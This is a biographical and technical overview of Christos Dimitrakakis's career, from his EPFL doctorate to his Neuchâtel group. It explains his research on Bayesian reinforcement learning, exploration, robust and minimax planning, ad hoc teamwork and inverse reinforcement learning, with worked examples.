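# Christos Dimitrakakis: career and research, from an EPFL doctorate to a professorship at Neuchâtel

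## What path led from the doctorate to the professorship at Neuchâtel?

Christos Dimitrakakis is a machine learning researcher who leads a group on reinforcement learning and decision making at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. He received his doctorate in 2006 from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, and was later affiliated with institutions in Austria, the Netherlands, Germany, Switzerland again, Sweden and Norway. Much of his work is about how to make good decisions with incomplete knowledge of the world. He has also worked on privacy, fairness and computer security, often using the same statistical tools.

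Reinforcement learning is learning to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and rewards. The agent is whoever or whatever chooses an action at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the aim is to find a policy with a high expected total reward.

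The agent often does not know the probabilities or the rewards. One response is to assign a probability to each hypothesis about them. These probabilities are called the prior before the agent sees data and the posterior afterwards. Dimitrakakis's doctoral thesis, *Ensembles for sequence learning* (2006), illustrates this with a coin that may be fair or biased. Suppose the biased coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely. If 90 of 100 throws come up heads, the posterior favours bias by about 10<sup>16</sup> to one, and anyone offered a bet on the next throw should decide accordingly. The problem becomes sequential if the bettor can also choose after each bet whether to continue.

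### From electronics to machine learning

According to the curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, Dimitrakakis earned a bachelor's degree in electronic systems engineering at the University of Manchester (1993–1997) and a master's in telecommunications and information systems at the University of Essex (1997–1998). His master's thesis applied genetic programming, a search method that breeds and selects candidate solutions over many generations, to network layout. He then worked as a freelance programmer in Britain and spent 2000–2001 at the chip maker Atmel in Patras, Greece, as a software and firmware developer and technical manager.

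He was already interested in reinforcement learning by then. In 1999 he wrote a paper on reinforcement learning with continuous action values, which he lists in the CV as not peer-reviewed. In his acknowledgments he also credits Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and writes that without Sutton's encouragement he would "never have embarked upon this PhD".

In 2001 Dimitrakakis joined the machine learning group at Idiap, a research institute in Martigny, as a research assistant, and in 2003 he began his doctorate at EPFL. Hervé Bourlard directed the thesis and Samy Bengio co-directed it. Dimitrakakis calls Bengio his supervisor and thanks him for guidance during the writing, so Bengio seems to have been more closely involved than Bourlard. Holger Schwenk, Andrew Morris and Aude Billard were the other jury members. Funding came from Idiap, two Swiss National Science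 Foundation grants and a Swiss national research centre on interactive multimodal information management.

The thesis is half about speech recognition and half about sequential decisions, and Dimitrakakis built his career on only the second topic. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Christos Dimitrakakis*, lists papers with Bengio from 2004 to 2011. The last of these, a journal article on speech recognition, is also his last paper on speech.

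While at Idiap, he also began working on a side project in 2002, TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), writing code for the simulation, car control and sound. His publication list at Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg where he later worked, includes a 2013 release of the simulator on which he is the second of six authors.

### Leoben, Amsterdam and Frankfurt

For the next four years, the best evidence is the affiliations on his papers. Each shows where he was in a given month, but not when he arrived, when he left or what rank he held.

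In *Cost-minimising strategies for data labelling*, Dimitrakakis and Savu-Krohn (2007) give their address as the Chair of Information Technology at the University of Leoben in Austria. The paper is about when to stop paying people to label training data, and it combines the model's expected quality and the price of the labels into a single cost to minimise. Dimitrakakis and Peter Auer jointly supervised Christian Savu-Krohn's doctorate, and his thesis used the same strategies to sort images. Ronald Ortner, with whom Dimitrakakis published a textbook on decision making under uncertainty in 2022, is also at Leoben.

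In 2008 he published three papers with Michail Lagoudakis of the Technical University of Crete on using simulated trial runs to improve policies. Two technical reports from the University of Amsterdam followed in April and June 2009, and one from the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS) in May 2010. All three reports concern Bayesian methods for planning or for predicting sequences.

Soon after the Frankfurt report, Dimitrakakis published work from two further collaborations. He and Constantin Rothkopf published two papers in 2011 on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. He also worked on neuroscience with Jochen Triesch. In a 2013 article, they and Pengsheng Zheng explained the statistics of synaptic connection strengths in the cortex, and he wrote a book chapter on human motor control with Triesch, Rothkopf and Luca Lonini.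 He has published little on the brain since, but has continued to work on inverse reinforcement learning.

His longest-running outside collaboration also began in this period. He and Aikaterini Mitrokotsa, a security researcher, co-wrote a paper on detecting network intrusions for a conference in October 2007, and they continued to publish together until 2018. Part of that work, with the EPFL cryptographer Serge Vaudenay between 2010 and 2015, concerns distance bounding, in which a device proves it is physically close by answering challenges within a short time. Like reinforcement learning, distance bounding involves decisions under uncertainty. Noise on the channel can make an honest device fail and a lucky attacker pass, so the verifier must choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss low.

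### The Marie Curie project at EPFL

He returned to Lausanne on a Marie Curie grant for a project called ESDEMUU. The grant came from the European Union's 2010 call for Intra-European Fellowships, which paid experienced researchers to work at a host institution in another European country.

According to the project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, statistical decision theory defines the optimal plan, but nobody can compute it exactly in most problems of interest. The project aimed to find efficient approximations in three stages. The first was to develop algorithms with provable efficiency for discrete environments in which the agent sees the full state, the second was to extend them to continuous environments and to ones the agent sees only in part, and the third was to let several agents plan together in an unknown environment. Dimitrakakis also undertook to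 release open-source code and to compare methods on standard benchmarks. For a more realistic test, he chose network intrusion, in which a defender has to detect malicious users and respond to them.

The argument for choosing the host was its record in distributed planning, and both it and Dimitrakakis had already worked on intrusion detection. His entry in EPFL's publication archive, *Dimitrakakis, Christos*, places him in the artificial intelligence laboratory (LIA). There he worked with Boi Faltings, and the two co-supervised the doctoral students Brammert Ottens and Florent Garcin.

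Judging by their subjects, his publications of the time follow the plan fairly closely. He co-wrote several papers on Bayesian reinforcement learning in 2013 and 2014, some for continuous environments, with Nikolaos Tziortziotis, a doctoral student at the University of Ioannina whom he supervised with Konstantinos Blekas. A 2012 paper with Ottens and Faltings covers coordination among many agents under shared constraints. Another from that year, with Mitrokotsa, is about when a network should blacklist a suspicious node. The personalised news recommender that he built with Garcin and Faltings in 2013 fits the plan less closely. For the open-source code, he had Beliefbox, a library for statistical decision making that he had started by 2007, with Tziortziotis and Aristide Tossou as co-authors.

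### Chalmers, with ties to Harvard and Lille

He was probably at Chalmers by the autumn of 2013. The university's site holds the opening slides of his course *Decision making under uncertainty*, dated 29 October (Dimitrakakis, 2013). They divide the subject into learning (modelling one's uncertainty about the world) and planning (making the best decisions given what one knows). The applications he lists include robust optimisation, cryptography and clinical trials. Later evidence is firmer. In December 2014 he published with Emmanouil Androulakis, whose master's thesis he supervised at Chalmers, and his first Chalmers doctoral student started in 2015.

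His rank on arrival is harder to establish. Chalmers' undated staff profile, *Christos Dimitrakakis*, lists him as "Senior forskare" (senior researcher) in the data science and AI division, but that may describe only the last part of his time there.

The grants are better documented. The university's research database, Chalmers' *Christos Dimitrakakis*, has four projects under his name:

| Project | Years | Funder | His part |
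|---|---|---|---|
| SwissSenseSynergia | 2015–2017 | Swiss funding, through the materials institute Empa | with Tossou and Mitrokotsa |
| ACE, on approximate algorithms and computing systems | 2015–2018 | Swedish Research Council | one of a large team |
| Learning, privacy and the limits of computation | 2016–2019 | Swedish Research Council | the only researcher named |
| Mechanisms for secure and private machine learning | from 2020 | CHAIR, Chalmers' AI research centre | with Mitrokotsa |

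At least two of the four involve privacy. Dimitrakakis also published on differential privacy with Benjamin Rubinstein of Melbourne and Blaine Nelson of Google between 2013 and 2017. Differential privacy guarantees that one person's data changes the probability of any output by only a bounded factor.

Dimitrakakis's links to Harvard and Lille also belong to this period, but they are less well documented. Chalmers' *Main research areas*, a page about his group, lists David Parkes of Harvard and Daniil Ryabko of INRIA-Lille, a French national computing institute, among his collaborators. This shows joint work or contact, but no title or start date is on record for him at either place, and the page doesn't establish that he held a post. Between 2016 and 2019 he and Parkes published a substantial run of papers on AI systems that help people and on fairness in automated decisions, with Goran Radanovic,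 Yang Liu and Paul Tylkin among the co-authors. Radanovic now leads a group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, and Liu is a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz.

### Three universities at once

Dimitrakakis moved to Neuchâtel gradually, and for a time he had group members at three universities. The first was the University of Oslo, where he lists his interests as artificial intelligence and society, differential privacy and reinforcement learning, and offers several doctoral positions. In February 2021 he posted a paper with two Oslo doctoral students, Thomas Kleine Buening and Meirav Segal, so the Oslo group existed by then.

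Six months later, on 21 August 2021, Dimitrakakis (2021), in *[Jobs] PhD position at the university of Neuchatel* invited applications to "our group" at Neuchâtel, in reinforcement learning, privacy or fairness. On 26 October, Dimitrakakis (2021), in *PhD Position in Reinforcement Learning at the University of Neuchatel, Switzerland*, advertised again with a narrower focus. He asked for an interest in exploration, partial information and the theory of reinforcement learning, and set a deadline of 30 November. In both notices, he gave 1 February 2022 as the starting date and promised visits to "other group members" in Oslo and at Chalmers.

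He was recruiting for Neuchâtel by August 2021 and still had ties to the other two. The first Neuchâtel courses he lists are from autumn 2022. His contract could have begun at any point around those dates, and the advertisements alone are not enough to determine when.

At Neuchâtel, Dimitrakakis won a Swiss National Science Foundation grant called "Fair AI in Heterogeneous Societies". He announced it on his website, where the teaching list runs to autumn 2023, and said he was hiring doctoral students. The title suggests a focus on fairness among people who differ, a theme shared by at least one later paper from the group. In that 2025 paper, he, Jakub Tluczek and Victor Villin wrote about fair contracts between a principal, who sets the terms, and agents of different types. The grant may or may not have funded this work.

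### Students and postdocs

The table covers the people who have worked in his groups since 2015. The subjects listed for Tluczek, Yilmaz and Nana come from their 2025 papers with him.

| Name | Role and place | Subject | Later post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristide Tossou | PhD, Chalmers, 2015–2019 | secure and private machine learning and decision making | LG AI |
| Divya Grover | PhD, Chalmers, 2017–2022 | efficient Bayesian planning | Boeing |
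| Hannes Eriksson | PhD, Chalmers, 2017–2023 | risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, autonomous vehicles | Zenseact |
| Emilio Jorge | PhD student, Chalmers | uncertainty in reinforcement learning | |
| Debabrota Basu | postdoc, Chalmers, 2018–2020 | reinforcement learning, differential privacy, adversarial machine learning | INRIA |
| Milad Maleki Pirbazari | postdoc, Chalmers | reinforcement learning | Volvo |
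| Thomas Kleine Buening | PhD, Oslo | collaboration between humans and AI | postdoc, ETH Zurich |
| Meirav Segal | PhD, Oslo | fairness in AI | postdoc, University of Zurich |
| Anne-Marie George | postdoc, Oslo | combining people's preferences under uncertainty | faculty, Oslo |
| Andreas Athanasopoulos | PhD student, Neuchâtel | fairness | |
| Victor Villin | PhD student, Neuchâtel | reinforcement learning | |
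| Jakub Tluczek | PhD student, Neuchâtel | fair contracts | |
| Elif Yilmaz | PhD student, Neuchâtel | two-player games with limited feedback | |
| Hortence Nana | PhD student, Neuchâtel | selecting cohorts of candidates, fair matching | |

People from the two older groups went in different directions. All three who finished doctorates at Chalmers went into industry. Eriksson's move was the most direct, since he wrote on reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles and joined Zenseact, a Swedish company that makes driving software. Both Oslo doctoral students took postdoctoral posts in Zurich, and George stayed at Oslo. With so few people, the difference may reflect individual choices more than anything about the groups.

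Researchers at the three sites worked as one network. In 2023 Dimitrakakis, Kleine Buening from Oslo, and Eriksson, Grover and Jorge from Chalmers published a paper on how to choose a policy against the least favourable prior. In 2025 he wrote with Athanasopoulos at Neuchâtel and George at Oslo on stable matching, which pairs two sides, such as students and universities, so that no two parties would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. He also kept publishing with people who had left. Basu co-wrote a paper with him and Jorge in December 2024, more than four years after Basu's postdoc.

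Kleine Buening also brought in new collaborators, Aadirupa Saha and Haifeng Xu. With them, he and Dimitrakakis published two conference papers in 2024 on recommender systems whose content providers behave strategically, for instance by writing clickbait. The doctoral topics at Chalmers had mostly been planning, risk and privacy for a single learner, whereas the Neuchâtel students' 2025 papers are about games, contracts, matching and the choice of candidates, where several parties have their own interests and each one's outcome depends on what the others do.

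### Teaching and service

His teaching has changed along similar lines. The 2013 Chalmers course covered decisions under uncertainty in general. At Neuchâtel he has also taught reinforcement learning and decision making, but his first term there, in autumn 2022, included one course on fairness and privacy in machine learning and another on advanced topics in learning, privacy and fairness. That term he also taught "Intuitive statistics", a digital-skills course that includes data visualisation. He taught a master's course in machine learning and data mining in 2023, and bachelor's courses in artificial intelligence and machine learning in 2024.

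At Chalmers he also supervised many master's students, on subjects including Wi-Fi optimisation, recommender systems and the statistics of when hackers publish software exploits. One of them, Eriksson, wrote his master's thesis on adaptive experiment design before staying for the doctorate. Another, Firas Jarboui, co-wrote Dimitrakakis's first report with Parkes on helper agents, in 2016.

Most of his service to the field has been in the overlap between machine learning and security. In September 2010 he co-organised a workshop in Barcelona on privacy and security in data mining, and he and Mitrokotsa were among the editors of its proceedings. In 2012 they and Tom Karygiannis edited an IEEE journal's special section on learning, games and security. He then helped to run AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security held with a leading computer security conference, in Berlin in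 2013, Scottsdale in 2014 and Denver in 2015. Nelson, Rubinstein and Mitrokotsa each co-organised at least one of those editions, so the workshop drew on the same group of collaborators as his papers on privacy. He was also one of six people responsible for the programme of a 2016 workshop on the theory and practice of differential privacy.

In his main field, he organised the 2014 Reinforcement Learning Competition, which tested learning algorithms from different research groups on common tasks. He, Guangliang Li and Tziortziotis described it in *AI Magazine* that year.

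## How should an agent act when it does not know how its world works?

With limited data, a learner often cannot tell which of several models is correct. The usual practice is to select the one that fits best and act as if it were true. In his thesis, Dimitrakakis instead explored keeping several models at once, as an ensemble. He used ensembles in both halves of the thesis, starting with speech.

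### Keeping several hypotheses

He gives several reasons for doing this. Selecting one model discards all the others, even though the data usually leave them with some probability. A full Bayesian treatment would average the predictions of every possible model, weighted by its posterior probability. That average can rarely be calculated exactly, but a finite set of models can approximate it. Finding good weights for a set of decent models can also be easier than finding one excellent model.

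The thesis uses two standard ways to build an ensemble. Bagging trains each model on a different random resample of the training data and gives all models equal weight. Boosting trains the models one after another, with more emphasis each time on the examples that earlier models got wrong. Models with fewer errors count for more in the final decision.

Both methods are easy to apply when each example needs a single label. Speech is harder because the output is a word sequence of unknown length, so the models cannot simply vote on it. Dimitrakakis first trained ensembles of hidden Markov models to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of speech. These models describe a sound as a series of unobserved states, each with its own distribution of acoustic measurements. To recognise whole sentences, he moved all the models through their states in step and averaged the probabilities they assigned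 to the sound at each moment.

Better phoneme recognition doesn't guarantee fewer wrong words, so he also designed a form of boosting that targets the word error rate. This is the number of words a system inserts, deletes or substitutes, divided by the number of words spoken. Because knowing that a sentence is wrong doesn't show where in the recording the mistake happened, his method put extra training weight on the stretches where the system had produced wrong words.

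He tested all this on recordings of spoken numbers with a vocabulary of 30 words, using 3,233 utterances for training and 1,206 for testing.

| System | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, trained on separate phonemes | 7.52% |
| Single model, trained further on whole sentences | 7.04% |
| Boosting on phonemes | 6.81% |
| Boosting on word errors | 6.75% |
| Bagging on phonemes | 5.97% |

Bagging, the simplest of the three ensemble methods, beat each of the others with at least 99% confidence. Neither form of boosting was clearly better than the single model given further training. In preliminary experiments, a single model that took account of each phoneme's neighbours reached 4.8%. Bagging improved this to 4.5%, while boosting did no better than 5.1%. On this task, using a more realistic model of speech helped more than combining simple ones, and Dimitrakakis draws much the same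 conclusion.

The thesis then connects ensembles with reinforcement learning in two ways. In one experiment, a controller chose which of several neural networks should classify each example and learn from it, and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer. On nine standard datasets, this method had the lowest error on two, boosting on three, a single network on three and an older method of combining networks on one. Neither of the controller's two wins was statistically significant. The experiment provides little evidence about long-term planning, because the controller's choice did not affect which example came next.

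The other connection had more bearing on his later work. The members of the ensemble are different estimates of the reward an action will bring, and the spread among them indicates how much the agent still has to learn. He tested this on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options (16 or 128 in his tests) whose average rewards are unknown. He describes the tasks as simple and the performance as comparable with the best methods of the time.

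### The value of finding out

An agent that always takes the action that looks best now may never discover that another is better. Exploration means giving up some immediate reward to take an action the agent can learn from.

Suppose an agent knows that one option gives a reward of 0.5 in every round. There is a 0.4 probability that a second, untried option gives 1 in every round; otherwise it always gives 0. With one round left, the known option is better because the second has an expected reward of only 0.4. With ten rounds left, the agent can try the second option once and switch back if it gives 0. It then gets a total of 10 with probability 0.4 and 4.5 with probability 0.6, an average of 6.7, compared with 5 if it never tries the second option. Trying it is slightly better even with two rounds left (1.1 against 1).

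An agent that keeps only its most probable hypothesis gets this wrong. It assumes that the second option yields nothing, never tries it and earns 5. Merging the two hypotheses into one average world doesn't help, because the second option then seems to yield 0.4 in every round, still less than 0.5. The agent has to keep the hypotheses separate and plan for how its belief will change.

The Bayesian treatment of exploration makes the agent's belief part of its situation. Each action yields a reward and updates that belief. The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total reward under the prior. It needs no separate rule for when to explore, because the expected reward already includes the value of information.

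The difficulty is computing the best plan. In the example, one try reveals the answer, so there are few plans to compare. Usually a result only shifts the agent's belief. If both options paid out at random with unknown probabilities, each round would have two possible actions and two possible outcomes, and ten rounds would have 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, possible histories. A complete plan must specify an action after every history that could arise under it, so the number of plans grows too fast for an exact search in most problems.

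### Spending simulations where they help

A similar trade-off arises when the agent has a simulator, because every simulated trial takes computing time. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008) improved an algorithm that Lagoudakis developed with Ronald Parr. The original algorithm takes a set of states and simulates each possible first action many times, following the current policy afterwards. These simulated runs are called rollouts. If one action is clearly best in a state, that state and action become a training example for a classifier, and the classifier becomes the next policy. The cycle repeats until the policy stops improving.

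The original algorithm gave every state the same number of rollouts. In some states this was too many, because the best action was obvious after a few. In others the actions were so close that no practical number of rollouts could separate them. Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis treated the states like the options in a bandit problem and decided after each sample which state to examine next. Their most successful rule favoured states where the best action had a large lead over the second best, and states they had sampled only a few times.

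They stopped sampling a state once one action's lead over the others was too large to attribute to chance. With three actions, returns that differ by at most 1, and a 10% tolerance for choosing the wrong action, the lead has to reach 0.39 after 10 samples but only 0.12 after 100.

The experiments used two tasks, balancing a pendulum on a cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley. Each method had 375 runs, with different settings and random seeds. With up to 4,000 samples per run, the best new rule produced 180 successful policies on the pendulum, about six times as many as the original algorithm, which produced none with fewer than 2,000. The differences were smaller for the car. Overall, the new methods needed up to ten times fewer rollouts for policies of similar quality. The original algorithm also used the new stopping test in these experiments, so the test cannot explain the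 reduction.

A companion paper, *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis, 2008), covers the simplest case, with states spread over a regular grid. There too, sampling each state only as needed took significantly fewer samples than sampling all states equally.

Dimitrakakis and Lagoudakis concede that they used the bandit rules heuristically and that finding good settings still takes "laborious experimentation". Both test problems are small, with two state variables each and little randomness. The researchers suggest the low randomness may be one reason even a loose error tolerance worked.

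### A lower bound on the best plan

An agent without a simulator of the true world has only its belief to plan with. *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* (Dimitrakakis, 2011), which the ESDEMUU grant partly funded, starts from the fact that any policy's expected reward under the belief is a lower bound on the expected reward of the Bayes-optimal policy. Finding a high lower bound therefore also means finding a good policy.

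He searched among memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current state alone. Given a finite set of possible MDPs, his algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it selects the action with the highest average value across the MDPs, weighted by the belief, and records that action's value in each MDP separately. A common shortcut is to average the MDPs into one and plan for that. In an illustration with eight MDPs, his bound was much tighter than the shortcut's when the belief was uncertain. The two bounds coincided when nearly all the probability was on one MDP.

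In the two-option example, an agent that knew in advance which option was better would earn 7 on average (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5), which gives an upper bound. The best memoryless policy gives a lower bound of 5, because it cannot go back to the known option after a bad result. The Bayes-optimal value is 6.7, much closer to the upper bound, so the lower bound is loose here and no higher than what the shortcut earns.

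Dimitrakakis had the agent learn in an unknown world by recomputing its policy at intervals. Each time, it draws a number of MDPs from its current posterior, finds a policy that does well on average across them, and follows it for a while. He tested this on the Chain task, a standard test of exploration, with 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps each.

| Method | Average total reward | Range without the best and worst 10% of runs |
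|---|---|---|
| Planning for the average MDP | 3,287 | 2,518–3,842 |
| 1 sampled MDP | 3,166 | 2,748–3,582 |
| 8 sampled MDPs | 3,358 | 2,932–3,800 |
| 16 sampled MDPs | 3,376 | 2,946–3,830 |

With 16 samples, the average is less than 3% higher than with the shortcut, but the bad runs improve much more, with the lower end of the range rising from 2,518 to 2,946. Agents that planned for the average MDP often got stuck with a poor policy, while those that used a single sample explored too much.

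The theory doesn't explain these results. To guarantee a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible utility, his formula requires 27,000 sampled MDPs at every recomputation. He calls choosing the number this way "computationally prohibitive" and instead tried increasing numbers. With 16 samples, the guaranteed limit on the loss exceeds the largest possible utility, so the evidence for the method is the experiment, which covers one small task.

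### When no prior can be trusted

All of these Bayesian plans depend on the prior. If the agent in the example thinks there is only a 5% chance that the second option is good, it will never try that option, and will lose 5 if the option is good. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) asked what to do when there is no good basis for choosing a prior. They adopted the idea, from statistics, of preparing for the least favourable one. In their model, the agent plays a game against an opponent, conventionally called nature. The agent chooses a policy and nature chooses the prior, and neither sees the other's choice.

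If nature aims to minimise the agent's reward, the solution can be absurd, because nature can choose a world where no action gives any reward and every policy is equally bad. The paper therefore focuses on regret, which is how much less reward the agent gets than it would with the best policy for the true world.

In the example with ten rounds, never trying the second option gives a regret of 5 if the option is good and 0 if it is bad. Trying it once at the start gives a regret of 0 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. If the agent tries it with probability *q*, its expected regret is 5(1 − *q*) if the option is good and 0.5*q* if it is bad. The larger of these two values is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 10/11, which gives a worst-case expected regret of 5/11, or about 0.45.

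Nature can force the same expected regret by choosing the prior. If the option is good with probability *p*, the expected regret is 5*p* for never trying it and 0.5(1 − *p*) for trying it. The agent will choose the smaller, so nature does best by making them equal, at *p* = 1/11. This least favourable prior again gives a regret of 5/11. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the lowest expected regret the agent can guarantee always equals the highest that nature can force for a finite set of MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known rewards and a fixed number of steps, provided that the agent can randomise.

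An agent that knows the least favourable prior must still mix the two plans in the right proportion. At that prior, 1/11, the plans are equally good, so an agent that believed it could decide never to try the option and risk a regret of 5. The gain over an ordinary prior can also be small. With a prior of 1/2, the agent would always try the option, and its worst-case regret would be 0.5.

The paper presents two algorithms for larger problems. One alternates between adjusting the policy to reduce regret and adjusting the prior to increase it. The analysis of the policy adjustment refers to Dimitrakakis's textbook with Ortner, *Decision making under uncertainty and reinforcement learning*. The other algorithm repeatedly rules out priors that cannot be the least favourable. Each step very probably removes at least a third of the remaining possibilities, but the method requires an exact planner.

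In their experiments, the least favourable prior depended on the problem. For some bandit problems in which later rewards count for less, a formula called the Gittins index gives the Bayes-optimal policy, so they could study the priors directly. With two options, the least favourable prior they found was close to uniform and the same for both, so it gave the agent no initial reason to prefer either. With more options, or more weight on future rewards, it moved further towards middling payout rates.

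They then generated five random sets of 16 MDPs. The minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. They also tried an infinite family of MDPs, each with five states and two actions. The minimax policy was again the most robust across six different priors. In that setting, however, the algorithm finds only approximate solutions, without a guarantee. They leave open whether the agreement between the two sides extends to such infinite families.

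### Unknown partners

Sometimes the unknown part of the world is another agent. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met, without agreeing on a strategy first. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) treated each possible set of partners as a separate environment, so the prior is over partners. A common method is to train the agent equally often with each partner in a varied pool. They instead shifted the training towards the partners with whom the agent did worst, measured by the lowest score in one version and the highest regret in the other.

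They first used a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 4 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The agent trained with nine strategies and then met 512 new, similar ones.

| Training method | Average score | Worst score | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on lowest score | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
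| Focus on highest regret | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| All partners equally often | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Copies of itself only | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |

No agent can score more than 3 against a partner who always defects, so the first method has the best possible worst-case score. It trained its agent almost entirely against that partner. As a result, the agent mostly defects and never learned what to do with a cooperative partner, which is why its regret is high. The researchers think a policy with the same worst-case score and much lower regret should be possible.

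They also prove a limit on how far the worst score can fall when new partners resemble the training ones. In this experiment the limit is 11.25 points, which guarantees nothing when the score starts at 3, but the score didn't fall at all.

The second task was a cooking game in which two players, each with a partial view of the kitchen, earn 20 points for every soup they deliver. With new partners, the method that focused on low scores had a worst score of 66, compared with 65 for the one that focused on regret and 34 for equal training. With partners from Melting Pot, an independent set of tests, the worst score was 225 for the method that focused on low scores and 106 for equal training.

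Some of this advantage probably comes from faster learning rather than robustness. The method that focused on low scores also had the higher average with the training partners, 267 against 210, although equal training is designed to maximise that average, so equal training had evidently not finished learning within its 40 million steps. The authors suggest that shifting the mix of partners worked like a curriculum.

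They also concede that the regret version takes a lot of computation, because it requires the best possible response to every training partner. They approximated these responses, which may explain why the regret version did worse than the other version in the kitchen. The kitchen results come from three training runs per method. They cite cooperation with humans as a motivation, but all of the partners were programs.

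## How can a machine learn what people want and help them?

An agent exploring an unknown world can usually see the rewards it receives, but this may not be true when it works for a person. Only the person knows their own goals, and most people would struggle to write theirs down as a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning methods therefore search for a reward function that explains what the person did.

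More than one reward function can always explain a person's actions. If every outcome were worth the same, every action would be equally good, so a constant reward is consistent with anything a person does. People also make mistakes, so the best explanation of an action may be that it was an error. Dimitrakakis has mostly dealt with both difficulties by assigning a probability to each possible reward function.

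### Learning preferences from choices

*Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) treats the problem as preference elicitation, which means determining what someone prefers and by how much. The method assumes the environment's dynamics are known and starts with a prior over reward functions. A model of the person gives the probability of each action under each reward function. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the observed actions to give a posterior over reward functions.

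The model of the person is a softmax policy, in which the probability of action *a* in state *s* is proportional to exp(*ηQ*(*s*,*a*)). Here *Q*(*s*,*a*) is the highest expected total reward the person can get by starting with that action. The inverse temperature, *η*, measures how consistently the person picks good actions. At *η* = 0 they choose at random, and when *η* is large they almost always choose the best action.

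Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. Under one hypothesis, the person values tea at 2 and coffee at 0. Under the other, they value coffee at 2 and tea at 0. With *η* = 1, a person who prefers tea presses the tea button with probability e<sup>2</sup>/(e<sup>2</sup> + 1), or 0.88. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, one press of the tea button raises the probability of the tea hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.88. After three presses of that button, the odds are e<sup>6</sup> to one, or about 403 to one, and the probability is 0.998.

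With *η* = 0.5, the same three presses would give only 0.95. The learner usually doesn't know *η*, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis gave *η* a prior too and estimated it together with the rewards. They drew 10,000 samples from the posterior by a standard simulation method because an exact calculation is impractical in larger problems.

A learner that infers the goal can do better than the person it watched, because it can plan for that goal without repeating the person's mistakes. The researchers tested this on random MDPs and random mazes, averaging results over 100 runs. The policies from their main method were significantly better than the demonstrator's, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average. The demonstrators were programs that followed a softmax policy, as the learner assumed, so the experiments don't show how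 well the method works with people who make other kinds of mistakes.

### Several teachers

Demonstrations often come from different people, or from one person with different goals. Pooling them assumes they share one reward function, while treating each separately ignores what they have in common. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) gave each demonstration its own reward function and assumed that these functions come from a common distribution, which the learner also estimates. What it learns from one demonstration then improves its initial guess about the reward function behind the next.

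In random MDPs with one 50-step demonstration per task, this model did better than the pooled one, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. The pooled model slowly got worse as tasks accumulated.

In the same paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf call softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" and offer an alternative that puts a prior on how far the person's policy falls short of the best one. The learner first estimates the policy from the demonstrations, then calculates how much reward that policy would lose under each possible reward function. It gives more weight to reward functions under which the loss is small.

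They also prove a bound on the error from using a limited number of sampled policies, *K*, when the set of reward functions is finite. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the highest possible total discounted reward is 20. With *K* = 10,000, the expected error in the estimated value is at most about 0.7. The bound covers only sampling error, not error caused by a bad prior.

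### Unknown dynamics

Both methods require the transition probabilities, which the learner may not know. In a board game, they depend on the opponent's strategy. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, avoided estimating these probabilities. They described each situation by a list of features and estimated the long-term value of actions directly from the recorded play. One of their two algorithms also recovers a reward function, while the other estimates only the values. Both are faster than the earlier methods but give a single best estimate instead of a full posterior.

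Tossou and Dimitrakakis compared the algorithms with several that knew the dynamics. In blackjack, the version that recovers rewards beat all of them, and in a 32 × 32 gridworld both versions were competitive with the best. In tic-tac-toe, the demonstrator played a perfectly safe strategy. The learned policies scored higher than the demonstrator against a random opponent and never lost to an optimal one. They attribute the higher scores to small risks that the learned policies take to beat a weak player. All three tasks are small, and the researchers chose the features for each by hand.

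### Choosing what to watch

More demonstrations don't always help. If a maze has three equally good exits, a sensible person always walks to the nearest, and a learner that watches this person in the same maze a thousand times will never find out about the other two. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) let the learner change the maze between demonstrations.

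For each possible environment, the learner finds the policy that does best on average under its current beliefs. It then calculates the Bayesian regret, which is the extra reward it would expect if the true reward function were known. It selects the environment with the largest regret for the next demonstration.

With the drinks machine and even odds, the learner can expect 1 from pressing either button and would get 2 if it knew the person's taste, so the regret is 1. If both buttons gave tea, knowing the person's taste would make no difference, so the regret would be 0, and watching someone use the machine would reveal nothing about it. The rule also avoids impossible mazes, where the regret is close to zero because no policy earns anything.

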